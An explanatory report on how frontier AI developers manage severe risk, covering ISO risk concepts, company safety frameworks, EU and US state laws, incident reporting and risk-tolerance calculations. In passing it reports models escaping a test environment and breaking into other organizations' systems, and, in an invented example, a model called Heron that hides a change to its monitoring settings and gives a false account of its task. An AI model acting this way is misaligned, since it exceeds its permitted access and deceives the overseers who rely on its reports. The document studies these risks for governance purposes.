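# Risk management in frontier AI development: how rules and test results become decisions

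## What is risk management in a company that builds frontier AI?

Risk management means deciding how much risk is acceptable, finding out how much there is, and acting when there is too much. In companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it deals with the severe harms that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could cause or help people to cause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The company's definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

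Most of the work is making smaller decisions, long before anything of that size could happen. For example, someone has to decide whether a training run may continue after an odd test result, or whether staff may use a new model on the company's own code.

### Hazard, risk and safeguard

A garden swimming pool illustrates the basic vocabulary. The water is a hazard, a potential source of harm, and the harm is a child drowning. The risk is the likelihood of that harm combined with its severity. The likelihood depends on how often children play near the water, how often one falls in, and whether an adult is close enough to pull the child out. A fence with a self-closing gate is a safeguard, because it makes the harm less likely. Someone will eventually prop the gate open, so some risk remains even with the fence in place. This is the residual risk, which the owner must either accept or reduce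 further.

These meanings follow ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft product standards. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A pool can therefore be safe even though someone could drown in it. ISO/IEC advises drafters to replace the word "safe" with the objective where they can, for example by writing "slip resistant" floor covering. The advice suits AI companies too, because an outsider learns very little from being told that a model is safe until the company has stated which harms it means and how much risk of them it tolerates.

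A second standard, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, defines risk much more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. For the pool owner, this would include the chance that the pool raises the price of the house. For an AI developer, it includes the chance of a late release, a lawsuit or a rival's setback.

The two definitions can lead to different conduct. A company that considers only its own objectives can treat a risk by insuring against it, which leaves the people its product might hurt as exposed as before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of the field led from the University of Oxford, takes the order of the steps from ISO 31000 and gives priority to Guide 51 for their content. It counts only measures that make harm less likely or less severe, which rules out insurance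 and simply accepting the risk. That seems the right choice for frontier AI, since many of the people a severe incident would hurt have no part in the company's objectives. ISO has marked the 2018 text of ISO 31000 for revision.

### The cycle

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages. In planning, the company sets the scope, objectives, and criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable. In identification, staff look for sources of risk, the events that could follow from them, the consequences, and the controls that already exist, and they commonly record all this in a risk register. In analysis, they estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. In evaluation, they compare the estimates with the criteria from the planning stage. If a risk is too high, the company moves to mitigation, where it reduces the risk and reassesses it, repeating both steps until the risk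 is acceptable or the company gives up the activity. Monitoring, consultation and record-keeping continue throughout all five stages.

The procedure in ISO/IEC Guide 51 is the same loop with more attention to people. The designer identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, then considers the intended use and any misuse that a reasonable person could foresee, before listing hazards. The guide sets a fixed order of preference for reducing risk, with design changes first, guards second, and warnings and instructions last. For example, making a pool shallower is better than putting up a fence, which is better than posting a warning sign. The reason for this order is that design features tend to keep working, whereas guards fail or people get around them, and many users never read instructions. The designer must also check that reducing one risk has not created another that is intolerable.

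Filtering dangerous material out of an AI model's training data is the closest equivalent to making a pool shallower, because the model never learns the material. Ziosi and colleagues classify filtering this way, and they cite early evidence that it can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model but works less well on simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Because this preferred kind of safeguard is available for only some hazards, developers rely heavily on safeguards that, like a fence around a pool, leave the hazard in place.

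People regularly confuse two meanings of "evaluation". In AI companies, it means a test of a model, such as a set of hacking exercises with a score at the end. In the risk standards, it means comparing an estimated risk with a criterion. The companies' tests belong to the analysis stage and supply only part of what it needs. Ziosi and colleagues stress that such tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. A high score on hacking exercises does not show how many attackers will get access to the model, what they want, or how well their targets defend themselves.

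### Rules, evidence and decisions

Risk management is how a company uses its rules and test results to make decisions about risk. Governance, which includes the board committee and the published safety framework (the company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks), settles who has authority and under what rules. The testing team produces the evidence. A company with a committee, a framework and an excellent testing team still fails to manage its risks if the test report doesn't reach anyone who has to act on it. A choice counts as a decision here only if it has an owner, a deadline and a record.

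A risk owner must have both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. IADC's *Risk Owner*, an entry in a drilling-industry lexicon, reproduces this definition from the international vocabulary of risk management. A safety lead who will take the blame for an accident but cannot stop a training run has accountability without authority. An executive who can stop the run but never sees the test results is hardly better able to manage the risk.

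In August 2026, OpenAI had a deadline for responding to security alerts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated monitors send likely violations of critical security boundaries to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The important part of this rule is that pausing is the default when staff are still unsure.

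OpenAI has committed to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. These conditions are easy to overlook but probably more useful than the justification, because someone reading the record a year later can use them to check whether the decision is still justified.

Events of the same month show how a rule and evidence lead to a decision. OpenAI's safety framework has a threshold named "Critical" for cybersecurity abilities, and according to a preliminary finding, an upcoming model, Astra, might meet it. The finding came soon after a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for deployment, and kept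 its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides risk management in a similar way in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means working out what the system is for, whom it could affect and how, and it should give an organisation enough information to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Measuring covers tests and other assessments, and managing means responding to the results. Governing applies across the other three functions, and one of its provisions makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of development and deployment. The framework is not a checklist, and an organisation may carry out the functions in almost any order.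 NIST is now revising the framework.

### Where decisions fall in a model's life

A frontier model goes through six stages, and at each one someone can still decide not to proceed. In planning, the developer chooses the model's purpose, data and scale. In pretraining, the model learns most of its general knowledge from a very large body of text and other material. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and the training process adjusts it based on how the attempts score. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model. The fifth stage is external release, and the sixth is later updates, which may change the model itself or only the tools and permissions around it.

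OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups these into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behavior and on controls in the surrounding system.

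For some years, attention went mostly to the moment of release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required sufficient safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level, but for models at the "Critical" level, which have the most dangerous abilities, it also required them during development. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described two incidents that OpenAI disclosed within days of each other in July 2026, neither of which involved a model version available to the public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the situation to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board.

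In October, three US agencies, including NIST, published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices say that a developer should carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and should start or resume only when its leadership is satisfied. Ziosi and colleagues observe that outsiders still know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on release. OpenAI applies its governance framework to external deployments, but to internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight.

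An invented model, Heron, illustrates the whole sequence. In planning, its developer wants a model that can run long software projects. The developer asks what else such a model could do and which test result would make the company stop, and records the answers before there are any results that someone might want to defend. During pretraining, engineers test saved copies of Heron and find that it is not more capable than the developer assumed during planning.

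When reinforcement learning begins, the company has to consider what Heron could access if it took actions nobody had asked for. In the third week, Heron's score on hacking exercises jumps past the level set in the plan. The research director, who is responsible for the decision, stops the run, has engineers remove a network connection that the tasks never needed, and restarts it after a new test.

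Before staff get access, the director asks which company systems Heron may use and who will monitor it there. She allows it to review code but not to change security settings. Before release, she asks whether the residual risk is still tolerable when strangers, some of them hostile, can use the model. Outside testers defeat one safeguard, which delays the launch by a month.

Four months later, the product team wants to connect Heron to customers' email. The model has not changed, but the justification on file was based on Heron having no access to email. The company needs another assessment to find out whether the justification still holds, so part of the cycle starts again.

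### Why frontier AI strains the cycle

The first questions in Guide 51, about likely users and intended use, are harder to answer briefly for a general-purpose model than for a pool, because the same model may write school essays, search for flaws in software and advise a chemist. Other firms also adapt the model and build it into their products, which makes it hard to say where the developer's assessment should end and theirs begin. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. They class this as a shortcoming in implementation rather than a gap in the theory. Foreseeable misuse has long been part of ordinary product safety, so a developer that neglects it cannot blame this entirely on the novelty of AI.

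A harder problem is that developers learn what a model can do by building it. The standard cycle begins with criteria and a description of the product, but a frontier model's description is partly a forecast. On 1 September 2026, CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported that internal tests had shown Astra to be significantly more capable than OpenAI's best public model, and that it would need extra layers of protection during development as well as at release.

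Developers can respond by testing earlier and more often. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers work on snapshots of the model from different stages of training, according to its account in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The same model may do better with improved tools or more skilful prompting, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

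Plans therefore need revision halfway through, which is awkward because criteria are set first to stop people from fitting them to the result. Ziosi and colleagues count this tension between early commitment and continual revision among the real challenges that frontier AI poses to established risk management. A dated record of each change and the reason for it at least lets a reviewer see whether the company changed a criterion before or after a bad score.

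Frontier AI developers also have few accidents to learn from. Safety engineers in older industries can draw on long records of equipment and safeguard failures. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that many depend on voluntary reports, so they may reflect what drew attention more than what was likely or severe. Many AI safeguards are also too new to have a track record. A developer is therefore unsure both how large the risk was to begin with and how much its safeguards have reduced it. Expert judgement and step-by-step models of how a harm might unfold can fill some of the gap, but the resulting estimates are very uncertain.

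The incidents of July 2026, which happened after that review appeared, showed that a certain kind of event is possible, but a handful of cases at one company is too few to estimate how often it happens. A year without incidents would also be weak evidence that the next model is safe, because that model will be able to do more than the last. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group of companies and institutes with some foreign members, finds that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, and keep the means to take over from the system, roll it back or shut it down.

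## Which rules must a developer turn into procedures?

A developer of frontier models must follow both its own safety framework and the law. The two overlap more each year because the newest laws require large developers to publish a framework and impose fines for not following it. These developers still choose most of the content. California, New York and Illinois all require them to describe their thresholds for dangerous abilities, but none sets those thresholds or specifies a level of risk at which training must stop.

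### What company frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces these frameworks to an idea that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, put forward in 2023. The first company tried one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and METR counted how many of these frameworks contained each of nine elements.

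| Element | What the company commits to | Policies, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access and model behavior that keep people from using dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight of whether it follows the policy | 12 |
| Policy updates | Revising the policy from time to time | 12 |
| Model weight security | Protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft | 11 |
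| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Holding back a release if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stopping work on a model if safeguards are not ready | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |

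Promises to stop are less common than promises to oversee and update, and they could cost a company the most. Amazon, Naver and xAI stated conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. The counts record only whether an element is present, so they show little about how demanding it is. For example, METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while most of the others do not.

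### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act states the duties briefly, and the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

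Signing the code is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies with the Act another way, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A company that signs must create, implement and update a framework for keeping systemic risks acceptable. It must also send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The report covers the risks the company identified, its analysis of them, and its safeguards.

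Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) puts the deadline for the initial report at 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The company has 2 days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It then sends updates every 4 weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

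### California, New York and Illinois

California was the first US state to act. SB 53, which its governor signed in September 2025, requires disclosure. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers: publish a framework, publish a report before making a new model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. In 2024 the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, it included mandatory shutdown mechanisms, extensive testing before launch and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

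New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. New York may therefore add detail later without passing a new law.

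The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets different requirements for two groups of developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, is a "frontier developer". Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework, summarize their risk assessments at each release, and file a statement of who owns the company and whom the state should contact. The statute provides fines only for these larger developers.

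In California, a developer's framework describes how the developer "approaches" each required topic, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. This difference may matter, so a company that wrote its framework for California should check whether general statements of intent will still be enough in New York.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, copies much of this and adds an audit, which the other two states do not require (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on the company's internal controls and whether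 it has substantially complied. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit checks only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. The audit is still useful because it gives an outsider access to the records behind the company's published claims.

The main deadlines and fines compare as follows.

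| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same as New York |
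| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | 2 August 2025; enforcement a year later | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| Sources | Future of Life Institute, Future of Life Institute | Fisher Phillips, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) | New York State Senate, Davis Wright Tremaine | Illinois General Assembly, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) |

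As of early December 2026, the EU rules and California's law are in force, and companies have less than a month to prepare for New York's and Illinois's laws. The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer group. Companies are probably motivated more by the possibility that a state attorney general will publicly sue them over a promise they wrote themselves.

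### The White House accord

There is no equivalent federal statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

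The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways";
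- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems are fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet and set common standards. The passage about hacking followed several disclosures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had described four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

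Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it creates no legal duty or penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors who check different things.

The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. If the companies meet these deadlines, external auditors will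 be working about a year before Illinois requires any.

The accord is separate from a federal framework for vetting models before release. The White House reviewed that framework with AI companies in August. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the government planned to share the details only with select companies. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the framework with the state laws.

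### Turning one duty into a procedure

In New York and Illinois, the rule requiring an incident report within 72 hours is only a few lines long. To comply, a company needs a definition of an incident that staff can apply, a way to receive reports, a person to sort them, a severity scale and a way to track the deadline.

The definition is harder than it looks. Both states recognize four kinds of critical safety incident:

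- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or $1 billion of damage, actually causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

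The last kind of reportable incident excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, and is the only kind that can apply before any harm has happened. Under this wording, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, if it injured no one and did limited damage, would be reportable only if the models had also deceived their developer in the way the statute describes. A company that trained its staff to look only for reportable incidents would miss many of the events it most needs to learn from.

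OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes an incident response plan that uses broader definitions than the law does, chosen for operational decisions. Staff investigate anything that meets these definitions, and a separate analysis then determines whether the law requires a report. OpenAI learns of potential incidents through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press and reviews of activity on and off its platform.

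The example of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, shows how the remaining parts fit together. It is now 2027, and staff use Heron on the company's own code. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a monitor flags that Heron's account of a finished task does not match the activity log. The alert goes to the engineer on duty, who is responsible for sorting reports that weekend (the "triage owner"). By 9 p.m. she has confirmed that Heron hid a change to the monitoring settings and that no one was running a test.

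She now uses the severity scale. At the top level, where someone faces imminent death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Events at the middle level may be reportable within 72 hours, and the company handles events below that level internally. She chooses the middle level and calls the safety lead and a lawyer, who must judge whether the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

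If it does, the 72-hour reporting period probably began at 9 p.m. on Friday, and the report is due by 9 p.m. on Monday. In Illinois the period starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's text allows for either that moment or a formal determination, and a cautious company will use whichever comes first. If the engineer had waited to raise the matter at a 10 a.m. meeting on Monday, the company would have had eleven hours left to report.

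The initial report can be short. The Illinois General Assembly requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description, and both states let the developer amend the report later. The company can file by Monday without knowing the root cause, but it needs good records. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the European Commission's reasoning that the early signs of an incident are often scattered, and easily lost or overwritten by the time the company learns of the incident. Engineers therefore have to decide before anything goes wrong what Heron's logs will keep.

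### Why OpenAI keeps two frameworks

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to connect legal duties to work it already does, rather than writing a new procedure for each law and holding duplicate meetings. The document is both OpenAI's published framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU code. A single model report also meets the reporting duty under both. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code.

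Other parts of the document follow the legal timetable closely. OpenAI reviews the framework at least every 12 months and publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Every six months it decides whether the model reports for its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if, for example, a model's abilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

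The framework is less specific about incidents. OpenAI promises to report "within the required deadlines" and mentions procedures for determining severity, but it does not publish the severity levels or say who is responsible for triage. It may have good reasons to keep some of this private, but an outsider cannot tell from the document whether OpenAI could handle an incident like Heron's on a Friday evening.

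OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework when it published a separate governance framework in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The company says it keeps the two separate because the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the statutes, does not depend on legal computing thresholds, and can change as the science of risk management develops.

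Keeping ambitious commitments in a document separate from the frontier AI framework may also reduce a developer's legal exposure, an advantage OpenAI does not mention. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Separating the documents may not remove the exposure entirely, since both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

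A company's voluntary document may contain stronger commitments than its compliance document, but those in the compliance document are easier to enforce. Readers therefore have to check which document a commitment comes from to know whether the company must keep it or only intends to.

### The gap around internal deployment

One criticism of the compliance documents is that they reveal little about models that only the developer's staff use. This is partly because the laws in New York and Illinois define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer can use a powerful model internally for months without having to publish a report on it.

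The states require a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally. The developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. This secrecy is defensible because a description of weak points in a company's internal controls could help an attacker.

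It does make the published framework more important, and OpenAI's has very little on the subject. Apart from the limited scope described in the previous section, it allows OpenAI to approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not define extensive use or specify what staff must check before they get access. This looks thin given New York's requirement to describe such things "in detail".

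OpenAI does not respond to the criticism directly in the framework. Its closest reply is that the governance framework covers baseline legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further. The safety review OpenAI described in November, which takes place before a model moves from research to staff use, supports that position. The review answers the charge that OpenAI has no process for internal deployment, but not the complaint that outsiders cannot check the process.

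From January 2028, New York's regulator must send the governor and leading legislators an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, though the act does not require the report to be published. The regulator can decide whether to include anything about the quarterly summaries on internal use.

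## How does a developer decide how much risk is acceptable?

The laws in the previous section require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, but leave them to decide how much risk is too much. A developer can set that limit as a risk tolerance or a capability threshold. A risk tolerance is the highest probability of a particular harm that the developer will accept over some period, such as "at most a 1% chance a year of a cyberattack costing $500 million". A capability threshold is an ability that a model may not reach until the developer has added safeguards or made a new decision, such as "able to break into a well-defended network without human help".

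AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of this kind by early 2025.

### Why companies limit abilities rather than harm

Older industries set numerical limits on the probability of harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk of killing any given member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth, and many industries have a similar middle band.

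*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why AI companies do not simply copy this. A developer can test whether a model finds flaws in software, but estimating the risk also requires information about the attackers and their targets. Governments hold much of that information, while the companies know what their models can do and how people use them. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to define risk tolerances, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds.

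Companies have mostly skipped defining a risk tolerance. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds tended to consider whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, but not how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way may be too strict, because attackers may never get access to the model or society may improve its defences. It may also allow far more risk from one ability than from another, so a company could unknowingly guard against a small danger more closely than a larger one.

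A threshold can describe a model's abilities precisely without specifying the risk. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way for a model to cross the threshold for automated research is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Staff could use evidence to argue about whether a model meets that definition, but the definition does not include the probability that such a model would lead to a catastrophe.

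### From a tolerance to a rule

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, propose a way to connect the two kinds of limit. The developer first states a tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per unit of time. If the severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe the event in words and limit only its probability.

The tolerance works like a budget that the developer divides among the model's abilities. A company that wants a very good coding model might allot most of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks, leaving less for other risks. Dividing the budget matters because separate risks add up. As Koessler and colleagues recount, US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. AI companies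 tend to judge each risk separately, and Ziosi and colleagues found that they often omit or don't explain how the risks combine, so a company can stay within all its limits without knowing its total risk.

The developer then builds a risk model, which sets out the steps from an AI model's ability to a harm. For a cyberattack, the steps might be finding a way in, avoiding detection and causing damage. Experts estimate the probability of each step with and without the AI model. Campos and colleagues suggest asking them questions such as which hacking task an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. A test built from tasks chosen this way would link its results to an estimated change in real-world risk, which most tests don't do.

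The developer then pairs each key risk indicator, which measures how much risk is present, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Each pair has the form "if ability reaches X, safeguards must reach Y". In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must have level 3 protection on a published security scale. This is meant to keep the chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1% a year. They acknowledge that links like this are hard to establish with current methods.

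Some risk indicators track conditions outside the company. If criminals start using language models much more, the risk can exceed the tolerance even though the developer has changed nothing. Control indicators can measure how hard a model is to steal or how often users get past its restrictions. For models capable of serious harm, Campos and colleagues also want positive evidence that the models will not cause it. As of early 2025, nobody had shown how to provide this evidence with high confidence for large language models.

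Choosing any two of the risk tolerance, the model's ability and the safeguards determines the third. If the safeguards cannot reach the required level, Campos and colleagues recommend that the developer pause development. They also recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to weaken a limit to meet a release date.

### A worked example

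Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, is worried about cyberattacks that kill more than 50 people. It believes that 20 groups a year attempt one. Each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without Heron and a 1 in 10,000 chance with an unprotected Heron. The developer will tolerate an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year.

The added risk is the number of attempts multiplied by the increase in the chance of success:

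20 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.0018 a year

The expected number of extra successful attacks is 0.0018, which is so small that it almost equals the probability that one occurs. That is about 1 in 560, or 18 times the tolerance of 0.0001, so safeguards must remove about 94% of the added risk.

The developer now has a pair of indicators. If Heron's test results reach the level at which experts expect 1 attempt in 10,000 to succeed, the safeguards must remove 94% of the added risk. The table shows how that percentage changes when the guesses change.

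| Attempts a year | Chance of success with unprotected Heron | Added risk a year | Share that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | None |
| 20 | 2 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 50% |
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0018 | 94% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0090 | 99% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0198 | 99.5% |

At 99% rather than 94%, the safeguards are allowed to let through only a fifth as much. If the developer plans for 20 attempts and there are really 100, the remaining risk is five times what it meant to accept. Nobody at the company is likely to know which number is closer, because most groups that plan such attacks keep them secret.

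The top row gives the developer a capability threshold. Heron needs no safeguards against this harm below a success rate of 1.5 in 100,000, but the requirement rises quickly above it. The developer can also start from the safeguards. If the best ones available remove 90% of the added risk, Heron may raise the success rate to no more than 6 in 100,000. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual situation for the most severe risks, because few safeguards exist for them and the main thing a developer can adjust is how capable its models are.

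A safeguard that removes 94% of the risk is much better than a filter that stops 94% of harmful requests. An attacker who needs only one success and has ten independent tries, each with a 6% chance of getting through, will get past the filter about 46% of the time. A developer that used the filter's score as its control indicator would badly overestimate how much the filter protects against.

### Where the tolerance comes from

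The calculation takes the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 as given. Choosing it means deciding how to weigh deaths against benefits, and no test can settle that. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries have mostly copied limits from one another. Some have looked at risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving, and a few have compared costs and benefits systematically.

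Limits on acceptable risk differ enormously. The acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people is 1 in a million under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, and 1 in 100 billion under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. An AI company could therefore find a precedent in other industries for almost any limit it wanted.

This is a good reason for someone other than the company to set the risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do, and Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Until regulators do so, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own tolerances, consult the public and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

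### OpenAI's severity line, tiers and margins

OpenAI's severity threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident determines which harms the company's governance framework covers, but it does not limit how likely those harms may be. A company could use the same threshold whether it accepted a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 10 million chance of such an incident each year.

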